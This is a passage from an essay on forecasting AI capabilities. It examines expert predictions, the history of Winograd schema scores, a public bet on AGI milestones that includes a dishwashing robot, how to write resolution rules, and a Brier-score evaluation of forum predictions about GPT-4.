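The second and third allowed only general improvements in training, so a fix aimed at the particular weakness would not count.

Ruthenis then lowered the confidence to 76%. The 95% had assumed that the argument of *A Bear Case* was correct, and Ruthenis was only 80% sure of that (0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76). Many experts who answer quickly probably make the same mistake and give the confidence they would have if their theory were true. The 76% is a minimum, because AI might fail at the tasks even if the theory is wrong. If it had a 20% chance of failing in that case, the total would be 80%. Both figures are well below the confidence the reader had asked for. To be 95% confident overall, Ruthenis would have had to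 name more impressive tasks.

The reader replied that most people could not suggest research directions in Ruthenis's field either, and that doing so more or less required AGI. Ruthenis also listed things that would prompt a change of mind, including AI building large software systems without human help. Someone similarly objected that an AI able to do all this would already be AGI, so the list contained no intermediate steps. Ruthenis accepted the objection and said the list was only meant to show that the theory could be proved wrong. So even a sceptic with a detailed theory had trouble finding tasks well short of AGI.

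Taylor Lunt, a programmer, wrote *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) in response to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development during that year. Lunt wanted a public record to be judged by. The predictions rest on a distinction between "shallow" thinking, which includes recall and step-by-step logic, and "deep" thinking, in which the unconscious mind makes useful new connections. Lunt thought language models were good only at shallow thinking, and so predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would not tell novel funny jokes, write clever prose or produce important scientific breakthroughs except by accident. Lunt also predicted that AI would not outperform most programmers, and that useful humanoid robots would exist only as demonstrations.

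One of the scenario's authors replied that he agreed with most of the list as a description of the most likely outcome, since the scenario showed faster progress than he expected. Predictions that both sides accept cannot show which side is right. He disputed the item about jokes, because he thought AI might already be able to tell them. That item was among the least impressive on the list and among the hardest to judge.

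Lunt guessed that AI would surpass the best human programmers in 2050, but called the date essentially worthless. Lunt was fairly sure about the next two years and did not claim to know about the coming decades. That is more natural for someone reasoning from the faults of present systems than the pattern in Yudkowsky's story, where the panellists sounded sure about the coming decades but unsure about the next two years.

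### How the lists stand in late 2026

Progress in mathematics is the biggest challenge to these forecasts. Ruthenis did not expect longer chains of reasoning to lead to AI solving mathematics, and warned that if it happened, the other predictions might fail too. High scores on the Millennium Prize problems were among the results that would change Ruthenis's mind. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that AI was proving dozens of esoteric theorems by the middle of 2026. Ruthenis's warning now looks important, although proving many theorems is not the same as solving mathematics.

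The theorems also bear on Lunt's claim about scientific breakthroughs, but they do not settle it. Esoteric results may not count as important, and Lunt could argue that mathematics is not science, or that the AI had too much human help. (Lunt has said that AI deserves credit only for what it does by itself.)

Even people who expected faster progress than Lunt did have underestimated it. In the same Planned Obsolescence post, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra reports that by early March, her January prediction about the length of software tasks AI could complete already looked too cautious. She had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. After a run of new theorems, she concluded that this prediction had failed, but when she checked, the case was less clear than she had assumed.

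Lunt expected broad agreement by the end of 2027 that language models had reached a plateau. Opinion has so far moved the other way. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how many experts who had doubted short timelines began in early 2026 to predict imminent, self-accelerating progress. In April, *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) rated 27 of the 53 predictions in the AI 2027 scenario as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. That is a better record than Lunt implied by calling the scenario "way off", although its most dramatic events were not due until 2027. Lunt's predictions about robots and jokes also have a year left.

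### Practical choices

Researchers who collect expert judgements have long tried to keep experts from influencing one another too early. In the Delphi method, developed by the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, experts answer separately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and then revise their own. The more recent IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") adds a discussion between two rounds of private estimates. Both methods suit the least-impressive question better than a panel does. At the panel, whoever spoke second had already heard the first answer and seen how people reacted to it. The smoke experiment that Yudkowsky described showed a similar influence, since students acted much more quickly when they had no calm companions to look at.

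An asker who can choose the setting should send the question a few days ahead and ask each expert to write down an answer, a probability and a reason before any discussion. In an hour, an expert can try a dozen tasks and reject most of them. The asker will no longer see whether an expert had an answer ready, but that was weak evidence anyway. An expert's failure to find an answer after several days would be much stronger evidence.

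Discussion is still useful afterwards, because no person follows the whole field. A colleague may know that a system has already done the task, or that a laboratory is about to try. The experts can then revise their answers in private, and the asker should keep both versions. If everyone moves towards the most senior person's answer without giving a new reason, the first answers are probably the better record.

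Anonymity makes it easier for experts to give bold answers, but also careless ones. For most purposes, a good compromise is to publish the tasks and probabilities immediately without names, then add the names after the deadline if the experts agreed to this at the start. If the target effect is a serious worry, the asker can leave the answers with a third party and publish everything after the deadline.

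The asker should also record who did not answer, and why. Yudkowsky's account gives the number of replies but not the size of the panel, so readers cannot tell what share stayed silent. A written form can let people say that they found the question unclear, ran out of time, would rather not answer, or cannot name a task short of AGI that they are 95% sure AI will not do in the period. The last is a substantive answer, and is unsurprising from someone who expects AGI soon. But someone who has just said AGI is decades away should be asked what AI is missing and why no simpler task depends on it.

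One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested adding the question to existing surveys of machine-learning specialists and following up with the same people later. Another pointed to 2011 interviews with AI researchers, some of which included a similar question. A survey gives people time and privacy, and researchers can count how many decline to answer.

An audience member asking a question at a microphone can't arrange any of this, but can offer to take answers by email the following week. The panellists would then have time to look for an example, so a refusal would be harder to attribute to surprise.

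## Turning an answer into a claim that can be checked

Of the two forecasts from Yudkowsky's panel, the one about Winograd schemas is much easier to check. The panellist who made it gave a score and allowed any technique, so anyone can compare the forecast with published results. The panellist who chose the dishwasher gave only a description, which could fit anything from a one-off laboratory demonstration to a robot that works reliably in people's homes.

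### When Winograd scores passed 80%

Even the forecast with a number is ambiguous, because researchers reported "Winograd" scores on three different tests. The original collection has 273 sentences. The pronoun problems from the 2016 contest came mostly from books and newspapers and do not form matched pairs. WNLI, part of a popular set of language tests, restates schemas as true-or-false questions. For example, a program is given the statement that the city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence, and has to decide whether it follows that the demonstrators feared violence.

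The same system can score very differently on these tests. *Commonsense Knowledge Enhanced Embeddings for Solving Pronoun Disambiguation Problems* (2016) reports a score of 66.7% for one system on the pronoun problems. *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning* (Trinh and Le, 2018) reports that the same system scored 52.8% on the 273 sentences, less than three points better than guessing. The panellist's "50, 60% range" could refer to either test.

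Trinh and Le improved on both scores by replacing the pronoun with each candidate in turn and using language models to calculate which version was more probable. After a remark about a trophy not fitting, a model trained on enough text should assign a higher probability to "the trophy is too big" than to "the suitcase is too big". Fourteen models combined in this way scored 63.7% on the 273 sentences.

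The big gains came a year later, from larger language models with extra training on similar problems. *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues, 2019) reports that Google's BERT model reached 72.5% after such training. Within weeks, other groups had passed 80% on WNLI, and *XLNet* (2019) lists three systems at 80.8%, 89.0% and 90.4% on 19 June. For *WinoGrande* (2019), Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues paid crowd workers to write tens of thousands of new problems. Training on these produced 77.6% on the original sentences in July and 90.1% in a revised version of the work in November.

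| Date | Source | Original 273 | WNLI | Pronoun problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Contest winner | – | – | 58.3% |
| November 2016 | *Commonsense Knowledge Enhanced Embeddings for Solving Pronoun Disambiguation Problems* | 52.8% | – | 66.7% |
| June 2018 | Trinh and Le | 63.7% | – | 70.0% |
| About October 2018 | *The forecast's deadline* | | | |
| May 2019 | Kocijan and colleagues | 72.5% | 74.7% | – |
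| June 2019 | *XLNet* | – | 90.4% | – |
| July 2019 | Sakaguchi and colleagues, first version | 77.6% | – | 75.0% |
| November 2019 | Sakaguchi and colleagues, revised | 90.1% | 85.6% | 87.5% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 88.3% | – | – |

The deadline is an estimate, counted from Yudkowsky's remark that one year was left, and could be off by a few months. The panellist was right on all three tests. The best score on the original sentences before the deadline was about 16 points short of 80%. Systems passed 80% on WNLI roughly eight months after the deadline, and on the original sentences between nine and thirteen months after it. The panellist's vague "80, 90%" made little difference, because scores rose from 80% to 90% within months.

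A rule against special training would have moved the date again. GPT-3 scored 88.3% in 2020 with no extra training on pronoun problems. Its predecessor, GPT-2, had scored 70.7% in 2019, also without extra training.

The record also weakens a remark in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Yudkowsky wrote that a big breakthrough had followed within months of the panel, and cited a paper with scores of up to 70% as an example. Kocijan and colleagues, in their 2022 history of the challenge, list a 2017 system with exactly that score, but on a modified version of the 273 sentences, and they warn that such versions were usually hand-picked subsets. Another system scored 69% on one chosen subset and did no better than chance on a different one. If Yudkowsky meant the paper on the 2017 system, the panellist had less reason to be nervous than Yudkowsky thought.

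On a small test, luck or a few answers can also decide whether a program passes. The contest winner got 35 of 60 problems right, and a program that guessed would do at least that well about one time in eight. On the 273 sentences, the gap between 77.6% and 80% is about seven answers. A forecast that depends on a threshold should therefore specify the exact test and whether a narrow pass counts.

### What the scores say about common sense

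Levesque had hoped that a program would need common sense to pass. The programs that passed his test did show that they could resolve pronouns that programs could not resolve in 2016, and simple word association cannot explain most of the improvement. Researchers found that the answers to 37 of the 273 sentences can be guessed from common word patterns. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired, which is easy to guess because people talk about repairing roofs far more than repairing trees. But even if the best system of 2019 got all 37 right, it must also have got nearly 89% of the others right.

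Passing the Winograd Schema Challenge did not show that these systems could use the same knowledge for anything else. A program may use the fact that large things do not fit into small ones to pick the right noun, but be unable to use it to plan how to pack a box. Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom helped create the challenge, concluded that it was easy to mark but not an adequate test of common sense. They cite experiments by Elazar and colleagues in which scores dropped significantly with stricter marking and changes to the task and training. They also report that models often chose the right noun but could not identify the right explanation for it.

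That verdict is fair for the systems of 2019, but it doesn't apply to today's. Elazar's experiments covered only models specially trained on such problems, and the history dates from 2022. Models also soon did well on WinoGrande, the larger test that Sakaguchi's group designed to remove shortcuts. *WinoWhat* (2025) cites a score of 87.5% for GPT-4, which saw only a few examples first, compared with 94% for people.

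None of this changes whether the panellist was right, because the forecast was about a score, but it does affect what an asker can conclude. At a 2012 conference, a colleague asked the designers whether passing alone would convince them that a system was intelligent. Anyone who names a task should answer the same question before the deadline. If the answer is no, they have probably named a stand-in for some other ability, and it is worth trying to name that ability instead.

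The more meaningful task may be harder to grade. In 2013, researchers suggested requiring systems to explain their choices, but the designers left this out because they had no clear way to grade explanations.

### What counts as emptying a dishwasher

A robot would count as having put away a dish without breaking it if it lifted one plastic cup out of an open rack, on the ninth attempt, in a laboratory where engineers had programmed in the cup's position. So would a robot that cleared a stranger's dishwasher every night for a year. The panellist surely meant something closer to the second, but the wording also covers the first.

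A much stricter version appeared in April 2022, when Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, made dishwashing one of seven conditions in a public bet. They defined it in some detail:

| | Loosest reading of the 2017 answer | The 2022 condition |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Unload some dishes | Load and unload an ordinary dishwasher, and stack the dishes in a cabinet |
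| Setting | Any, including a purpose-built laboratory | A natural starting arrangement, with no pre-programmed movements |
| Attempts | One success is enough | Every full test counts |
| Breakages | None in the successful attempt | Errors likely to break a dish in under 1% of tests |
| Speed | Any | Less than 120% of the average human time |
| Evidence | A short film | A film or report that gives failure rates and lets people time at least ten dishes |

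Readers still found gaps in the condition. One asked whether the robot had to wash the dishes itself or could leave that to the dishwasher. Another imagined a system that works only with one model of dishwasher, under special lighting, on crockery that engineers have scanned in advance. The same reader described a machine too big for a kitchen that sorts dishes with vibrating trays, electromagnets and foam padding, and has nothing like a hand. The condition also doesn't mention remote control, so a person in another room could steer the robot's arms, and anyone who called this cheating would have to appeal to the spirit of the bet.

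The 1% limit is more demanding than it looks. If it applies to whole loads of ten dishes, the robot can make a dangerous error on only about one dish in a thousand. If it applies to each dish, a robot at the limit would make such an error in nearly 10% of ten-dish loads. Showing that a robot meets either limit takes many trials. For the per-load limit, a tester would need about 300 consecutive error-free loads to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%.

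Each of these details can change a well-informed person's answer. A commenter who worked with robots thought the condition would not be met by 2030, and called the speed limit "particularly harsh". The same person expected a robot to do the job by 2030 if there were no speed limit and the equipment were known in advance.

Another commenter thought Boston Dynamics had already shown a robot doing this in 2016, though more slowly than a person. Barnett replied that the video showed a robot putting one cup into a dishwasher and one can into a bin, apparently by following a program. So two people who had read the same careful rule disagreed about whether the robot in the video came close to meeting it.

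About three years after the offer, the dish condition was still unmet, so by the strict standard the 2017 panellist's prediction held for years longer than it needed to. But a robot may well have been able to do the job by the loosest standard before the panel met, since lifting a cup out of a rack is not obviously harder than putting one in.

The same distinction applies to companies' 2025 and 2026 videos of household robots. An uncut video of a robot emptying a rack, with nobody steering it, is enough for the loose test. The strict test also requires a count of failures and a realistic running time. A viewer should ask how many attempts the company made, whether the robot had practised in that kitchen, and whether the video runs at normal speed. If the company does not answer, the video shows only that a robot did the task once, and the strict claim remains unsettled.

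### The rest of the bet

Barnett and Besiroglu made their offer in reply to a post that urged leaders of the effective altruism movement to raise the alarm about AGI. The post gave a chance of more than 30% that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. They bet that no more than one of their seven conditions would come true by the deadline. Barnett later went through the conditions and criticised nearly all of them:

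| Condition | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Scores were on course to pass 90%, and guessing alone earns 25% |
| A training run that used more than 10³⁰ calculations or cost $1 billion | The existing trend would get there in about three and a half years |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems were routine |
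| Over 80% on the hardest programming problems in the APPS test, at the first attempt | Incorrect programs could pass the test's checks |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold was probably easier than he had believed |
| The dishwashing robot | Probably still a good prediction |
| Tesla's self-driving software making fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive much farther than that in a lifetime |

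For the 2026 deadline, Barnett and Besiroglu offered even odds, and Tomás B. staked $500 against their $500. For 2030 they offered odds of 3 to 1 in their own favour, and Nathan Helm-Burger put up $1,500 against their $500, so they needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even. Barnett said he expected to lose the 2030 bet. Offering a bet shows only that someone finds the odds attractive, though some readers treated this offer as a forecast that the conditions would not come true. A person who is 95% sure that AI will not do a task should be willing to risk up to $19 to win $1.

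The shortage of takers is also weak evidence of what people believed. Several readers pointed out that if AGI arrived before 2030, winning $500 or $1,000 might no longer matter to them.

By the summer of 2022, Google's Minerva model had scored above 50% on MATH. Barnett downloaded the problems and found many of them much simpler than the examples he had seen quoted. He cut his estimated chance of winning to about 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. He conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December, both without waiting for a formal result, but they would have lost the 2026 bet anyway. By about 2025, AI had met the conditions on exams, mathematics and programming, and only the two physical tasks, dishes and driving, were clearly still open. The commenter who worked with robots had predicted that the exam, mathematics and programming conditions would all stay unmet until at least 2030.

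People were arguing over the bet's wording before the concessions. GPT-4 averaged well above 80% on MMLU, but the bet required 80% in every subject, and a reader asked whether OpenAI had published its scores by subject. When the British government announced a £900 million supercomputer, someone suggested that this would meet the $1 billion condition. Barnett answered that the money had to go into one training run, and a supercomputer can be used for many. He admitted he was tempted to pay early to avoid years of people declaring victory.

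A person who offered to take the 2030 bet wanted to cancel it if the major laboratories deliberately slowed down. Another reader then asked about GPT-4, which OpenAI had spent months testing between finishing it and releasing it. The person who had proposed the exception wasn't sure whether this counted. A bet with an exception needs to specify how to tell whether the exception applies, or the two sides will end up arguing about that instead of the prediction.

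### Why a failure proves so little

One sound demonstration is enough to show that AI can do a task. Showing that it cannot would require ruling out every prompt, harness, training method and budget, including those nobody has thought of, but in practice people stop after trying a few.

WNLI shows how misleading this can be. In 2018, BERT-based systems scored about 65%, which a program can get by always giving the most common answer. An observer could reasonably have decided that BERT was hopeless at such sentences. Kocijan and colleagues then got 74.7% with the same underlying model by turning the true-or-false questions back into a choice between two nouns and training it on similar problems. Another group reached 89% with BERT later in 2019.

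Small changes can matter too. Trinh and Le first asked how probable the whole sentence was with each noun in place. When they counted only the words after the noun, one of their models went from 53.8% to 56.4% without any further training. In another case the weakness was not where an observer might have looked. A reasoning program solved 84.2% of a slightly larger set of schemas when people prepared the sentences and supplied the background facts by hand, but fewer than half when software did this work. Its failures were mostly failures of reading. (The example is also a reason to say whether people may help, since 84.2% would otherwise pass an 80% threshold.)

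A low score can be a poor guide to what AI can do, because it may mean that nobody has tried very hard. When Barnett and Besiroglu made their offer, the best published score on MATH was 6.9%. Barnett later noticed that it came from a version of GPT-2, a small and already outdated model, and that the researchers had not trained anything larger on the problems. A reader argued that much of the ability Minerva showed a few months later must already have been latent in the models of the day. Barnett concluded instead that the problems were easier than people had claimed.

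This complicates any forecast with a deadline, because someone may discover later that an old system could have done the task. The model wording given earlier counts such discoveries, but that rule is hard to apply to the Winograd forecast. BERT dates from 2018, around the time the forecast expired, and the group that scored 89% on WNLI trained it on pronoun problems that had been available since 2012. Their system also scored 90% on the contest-style problems, though only 75.1% on the original 273 sentences. It is unclear whether the ability existed in 2018, because the model and the training problems were available but nobody had combined them in the right way.

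It is best to count new prompts and new harnesses for an old model, but not new training, because training produces a new system that did not exist at the deadline. Under that rule, the Winograd forecast stands. Late discoveries should also have a closing date, perhaps six months after the deadline, since otherwise nobody could ever mark a forecast as correct.

Successes need checking as well. Barnett found that programs could pass the APPS checks without being correct. The bet excluded results from models that had seen the test questions in training, but outsiders may be unable to tell whether a model had seen them. In 2024 a reader cited research that seemed to show that models had trained on MATH questions, because they did worse when researchers changed the numbers in the problems. Others replied that new numbers can make a problem harder for anyone, and that the researchers had not retested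 people on the changed problems. Using questions written after the developers have finished the model avoids most of that dispute.

### Writing the resolution rule

A resolution rule is the written test that decides whether AI has done the named task. The respondent and the asker should agree on it when the respondent gives the answer, while neither knows which details will matter. It has to cover these points:

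- What the system may use, including special training, tools and human help.
- Who chooses the test cases, and whether the developers can see them beforehand.
- How many attempts the system gets, and how many must succeed.
- How long each attempt may take and how much it may cost.
- What evidence counts, and the last date on which anyone can submit it.
- Who settles disputes, and what happens if nobody runs the test.

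For the dishwasher, a rule with a deadline at the end of 2028 might read:

> A robot empties a full household dishwasher and puts everything in the correct cupboards. It does this ten times in each of ten homes where its makers have never trained or tested it. A resident may show it once where things go, but after that nobody may touch or steer it. A load fails if the robot breaks something, leaves something behind or takes more than three times as long as the resident. The robot passes if no more than five of the 100 loads fail. The tests must take place by 31 December 2028, and the makers must publish all 100 results by 30 June 2029.

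The numbers are a compromise between how much the test proves and how much it costs to run. A robot that fails one load in fifty would pass about 98% of the time, while one that fails one load in ten would pass only about 6% of the time. The speed requirement is looser than in the 2022 bet because most people would not mind a slow robot that worked while they were out.

The respondent and the asker should choose a judge in advance. Barnett and Besiroglu planned to settle disputes about the robot by emailing the first author of the paper, post or video and asking whether the system met the conditions. That person knows the robot best, but also has a reason to say yes. It would be better to ask the author for any unpublished failures and let someone with no stake in the outcome decide.

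Even a careful rule does not guarantee that anyone will run the test. A company with a good robot may prefer to sell it rather than send it to ten strangers' homes to test a forecast. The rule can therefore let the judge accept other evidence, such as customers' records or an independent review, if it makes the judge at least 90% sure that the robot would have passed. Otherwise the forecast stands, but the judge should record whether the robot failed a serious test or nobody tried one.

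## Scoring many answers to the same question

When many people answer the same question, an asker can compare their stated confidence with the results. The August 2022 LessWrong thread *What's the Least Impressive Thing GPT-4 Won't be Able to Do* is convenient for this because OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months later and several participants came back to test their predictions. Few of them had written a rule for judging their predictions, so anyone scoring the thread has to settle questions they left open.

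The thread records what some forum users expected and is not a survey of experts. Participants chose their own tasks and could read earlier answers before writing. Many gave no probability, and the probabilities that others gave ranged from just over 50% to more than 99%, so few participants applied anything like a 95% threshold. At least one answer was not a forecast, because its writer had already seen GPT-4 fail to make a word from the letters of "Croatia" (it offered "carotid"; "aortic" would have worked).

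### Ten answers and what GPT-4 could do

Each of the ten answers below describes something a person could test and was given a probability before GPT-4's release. The table shows odds as percentages and "more than 60%" as 60%, and it uses each participant's first figure even if they later changed it. "Done" means that GPT-4 could do the task, so the forecast was wrong.

| What GPT-4 would be unable to do | Confidence | Verdict at release |
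|---|---|---|
| Solve a maze drawn in text characters | 97% | Undecidable |
| Beat the participant, a weak player, at chess | 92% | Undecidable |
| Play an unfamiliar board game as well as an average human beginner | 90% | Not done |
| Give today's date | 90% | Done |
| Recognise a figure, letter or number drawn in text characters | 85% | Undecidable |
| Write limericks that reliably rhyme and scan | 80% | Not done |
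| Play a simple game of hidden information, such as Battleship, consistently well | 75% | Undecidable |
| Explain how a new pawn rule would change chess | 70% | Done |
| Reverse short strings of English text | 65% | Done |
| Reliably count how often a word occurs in a sentence, beyond single digits | 60% | Not done |

The clearest wrong prediction was about the date. The participant had suggested that it might be the least impressive thing GPT-4 would fail at, and later admitted being wrong.

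String reversal took more testing. The participant had shown GPT-3 failing to reverse a sentence of about 80 characters, and expected GPT-4 to remain worse at this than an elementary school child. Shortly before the model's release, they narrowed the claim, saying GPT-4 would not consistently reverse 100 characters but that they would not be surprised if it could reverse 50. GPT-4 then correctly reversed a 76-character sentence from a reader. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on a version of GPT-4, made two mistakes on the same sentence but reversed the participant's own examples correctly. The participant judged the prediction wrong.

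That concession was generous, since nobody had posted a systematic test at 100 characters. Everyday sentences may also be the easy case. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) reports that GPT-4 restored the word order of reversed sentences 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% of the time when it was an unlikely one. The same may be true of letters. But the original forecast was about short English text, so "done" is the fairer verdict.

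The pawn rule would let a pawn advance up to six squares on its first move. To succeed, GPT-4 had to point out a non-obvious consequence and give a plausible reason for it. Bing replied that pawns would promote more easily, which would make pawn structure more important and give a large advantage to a player whose pawn had no enemy pawns in its way. The reply is close to one of the participant's own examples of a good answer, but the participant never judged it, and a stricter judge might call it too obvious.

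Of the forecasts that held, the one about limericks has the weakest support. The participant accepted a limerick that Bing wrote, but then tried several with GPT-4, decided that they did not scan reliably, and claimed a win. The participant judged their own forecast and gave no number for "reliably".

The evidence on counting is much better. In *Can We Count on LLMs?*, Ball, Chen and Herley (2024) asked GPT-4 how many times a word appeared in a list made up of two words, with 500 trials for each combination of list length and question wording. GPT-4 was right 70 to 97% of the time for lists of 10, where nearly all the counts were single digits, but only 7 to 44% of the time for lists of 30 and 8 to 21% for lists of 40. The tests used lists rather than sentences, and the researchers did not ask the model to count step by step, which might have helped. Still, GPT-4 was not close to reliable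 with any of the wordings once the counts reached two digits.

For the board game, all the evidence is indirect. One participant tried GPT-4 on a tiny game with four pebbles on a two-by-two grid, in which each player removes one pebble or two adjacent ones and whoever takes the last pebble wins. GPT-4 named the wrong winner. Another reader later posted a new answer as correct, and it named the wrong winner too, so a human judge had made the same mistake as the model. (The second player wins, by always removing the pebbles opposite.)

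*GameBench* (Costarelli, Allen and colleagues, 2024) tested players on nine obscure games without published strategy guides. The gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. The human baseline rated 1.76 and the best GPT-4 set-up, which reasoned step by step, rated 0.16, so the human would win about 83% of the time. But the human rating rests on few matches, and GPT-4 already knew the rules of these games, which should have made them easier than an unfamiliar game. *GTBench* (2024) found that GPT-4 won almost no matches against search programs at simple board games, but those programs play almost perfectly, so a human beginner would probably have lost as well. "Not done" is likely to be right, although nobody ran the test that the participant described.

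### The four undecidable answers

The participant who bet on the maze posted an attempt without giving a verdict, and had not yet tested the chess prediction. Both claims covered any honest program that passed moves to and from GPT-4, so a few failures with one program would not settle them. The participant also did not say whether the chess program could ask GPT-4 again after an illegal move, which could decide the game. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) reports that even current language models make illegal moves in unfamiliar positions, though checking whether a move is legal takes no strategic judgement.

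The forecast about text drawings is also undecidable, but for a different reason. People did test GPT-4, but the forecast didn't specify how often it had to succeed. The participant estimated that it succeeded very roughly 20% of the time. It did fairly well on extremely simple drawings but almost never recognised complex ones. GPT-4 passed if one correct answer is enough, but failed if it has to recognise most drawings. The participant said only that it had done better than predicted.

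No one in the thread reported a proper test of Battleship. Three of the games that Costarelli and colleagues used involve hidden information. GPT-4 with a harness for planning ahead rated highest of seven players in two of them and lowest in the third. All three games are more complicated than Battleship, and the ratings come from few matches, so they do not settle how well a model would play Battleship.

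### What later systems changed

Later models read text drawings better, but still far less well than people do. *ASCIIEval* (Jia, Yue and colleagues, 2024) gave models four options for each drawing, so guessing would score 25%. With the drawing supplied as text, GPT-4o scored 43% and GPT-5 scored 56%, against 98% for people. GPT-4o scored 80% on a similar task in *ASCIIBench* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2025). One possible reason is that the wrong options in *ASCIIEval* came from the same category as the right one, so a model might have had to tell one animal from another. A forecaster who had written "will not score above 60%" would have been right on the first test and wrong on the second.

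The board-game forecast is now much less safe. In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (Verma, Huang and colleagues, 2025), models played newly invented games against programs trained on those games. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet won 7 to 9% of the time, while models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1, won 31 to 36%.

A year later, *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with 32 people learning unfamiliar video games. The models needed about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time. The best model solved 65% of levels and the people solved 75%, but the figures are not strictly comparable because people moved on after 60 seconds whether or not they had won, while a model had to win twice in a row. The study tested only Chinese open-weight models, which are not the strongest available. The participant's claim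 might well fail today, although these games differ from a board game explained in words.

Counting and string reversal stopped being interesting once models could run code. Without code, models remained weak at handling single letters for years. *CharBench* (2025) tested models on counting and locating letters within words, and the best model, GPT-4o, averaged 71%.

### The Brier score

The usual way to score such a batch is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. It is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened:

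Brier score = [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] ÷ n

Here p is the probability that a participant gave to "GPT-4 won't be able to do this", o is 1 if the forecast held and 0 if it failed, and n is the number of forecasts. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Anyone can get 0.25 by saying 50% every time.

Squaring the gap penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A failed forecast scores 0.36 at 60% confidence and 0.81 at 90%, where lower is better. Squaring also rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks a claim is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70%, but 0.25 by exaggerating to 90%.

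| Answer | p | o | (p − o)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar board game | 0.90 | 1 | 0.0100 |
| Today's date | 0.90 | 0 | 0.8100 |
| Limericks | 0.80 | 1 | 0.0400 |
| New pawn rule | 0.70 | 0 | 0.4900 |
| Reversing strings | 0.65 | 0 | 0.4225 |
| Counting a word | 0.60 | 1 | 0.1600 |
| Average | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

The participants were 76% confident on average, and three of their six forecasts were right. Their combined score of 0.32 is worse than they would have got by answering 50% every time. If all six probabilities had been accurate, the expected score would have been about 0.17.

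This looks like overconfidence, but six answers are far too few to establish it. Even if every stated probability had been right, three or more of the six forecasts would have failed about 15% of the time, assuming independent outcomes. Ball and colleagues give the standard formula for a 95% margin of error, 1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/N), where q is the share observed and N is the number of trials. For three out of six, the margin is 40 percentage points either way, so the true rate could be from about 10% to 90%. Nearly 100 answers would be needed to reduce the margin to 10 points.

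Ball and colleagues also warn that the formula gives only a minimum, because it ignores every source of variation except sampling. The outcomes in this thread are not really independent, because a decision by OpenAI to let GPT-4 run programs would have made the forecasts about counting and string reversal both wrong.

A single answer can also dominate the score. The date accounts for 42% of the total penalty, and without it the score falls to 0.22. With the participant's revised figure of 80% for the date, the score is 0.29.

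The undecidable answers matter even more. If all four forecasts held, seven of the ten were right, against an average confidence of 80%, and the score is 0.20. If all four failed, only three were right and the score is 0.50. The forum can therefore look reasonably calibrated or badly overconfident, depending on how the scorer treats these four answers.

The Brier score also does not measure how impressive a task is. If the scorer adds the safe forecast that GPT-4 would not run at a reasonable speed on a home gaming computer, and counts it as correct at 99% confidence, the score improves from 0.32 to 0.28. People who choose their own tasks can therefore improve their scores by choosing safe ones. Carlini's *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (2023) avoids this because Carlini chose the questions.

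### Why so many answers were about letters and text drawings

The participants were looking for unimpressive tasks that were still beyond GPT-4, and many started from something that existing models got wrong. This led them towards oddities in how language models receive text. Models process text in chunks called tokens, which are often whole words or parts of words, and *StringLLM* (2024) explains that dividing text this way can lose detail about individual characters. The loss is worse for text drawings, because their meaning depends on which characters stand above one another. Jia and colleagues show a small drawing of a dog that becomes 13 tokens, with neighbouring characters joined arbitrarily.

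*Byte Language Models* (2026) shows how much can depend on this step. One group of models scored 3 to 18% at swapping characters, and another scored above 99%. The first group appears to read tokens, and the second to read text one byte (roughly one letter) at a time. Both groups scored above 94% at swapping whole words. So someone could have correctly predicted that GPT-4 would fail at a character-swapping task and learned almost nothing about its reasoning. However, tokens do not explain every failure. *StringLLM* found the lowest accuracy on strings of random characters, even though these are split into small tokens.

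One participant complained that most of the answers amounted to "judging a bird for being bad at swimming". They preferred a prediction that GPT-4 would be unable to write a convincing five-page story, since a language model ought to be good at that. The person who gave 85% on text drawings also said they would not be surprised if GPT-4 produced a new scientific insight that ended up in a paper, though someone who saw only the drawing prediction could easily have taken them for a sceptic. *gpt-4 prediction* considered adding Morse code to the thread, but decided that neither success nor failure would mean anything.

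Other answers were about equipment GPT-4 lacked. It could not know the date unless someone supplied it. One participant predicted that it could not brush a person's teeth because it had no moving parts. Another predicted that it could not play Twenty Questions honestly because it had nowhere to keep its secret word except in the conversation. A third argued that GPT-4 could probably read text drawings if it could display them on a simulated screen and look at the picture. Jia and colleagues' results support this. When they supplied the same drawings as images, GPT-5's score rose from 56% to 88%.

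In some cases a better prompt was enough to get a correct answer. When a participant first tried the pawn question on GPT-3, it said only that pawns would become more powerful. After the participant explained why that answer was inadequate, GPT-3 gave one that matched an example of success. So a model already on the market had arguably done something the forecaster was 70% sure its successor could not do. GPT-4 also solved the pebble game after a participant told it to write out every possible move.

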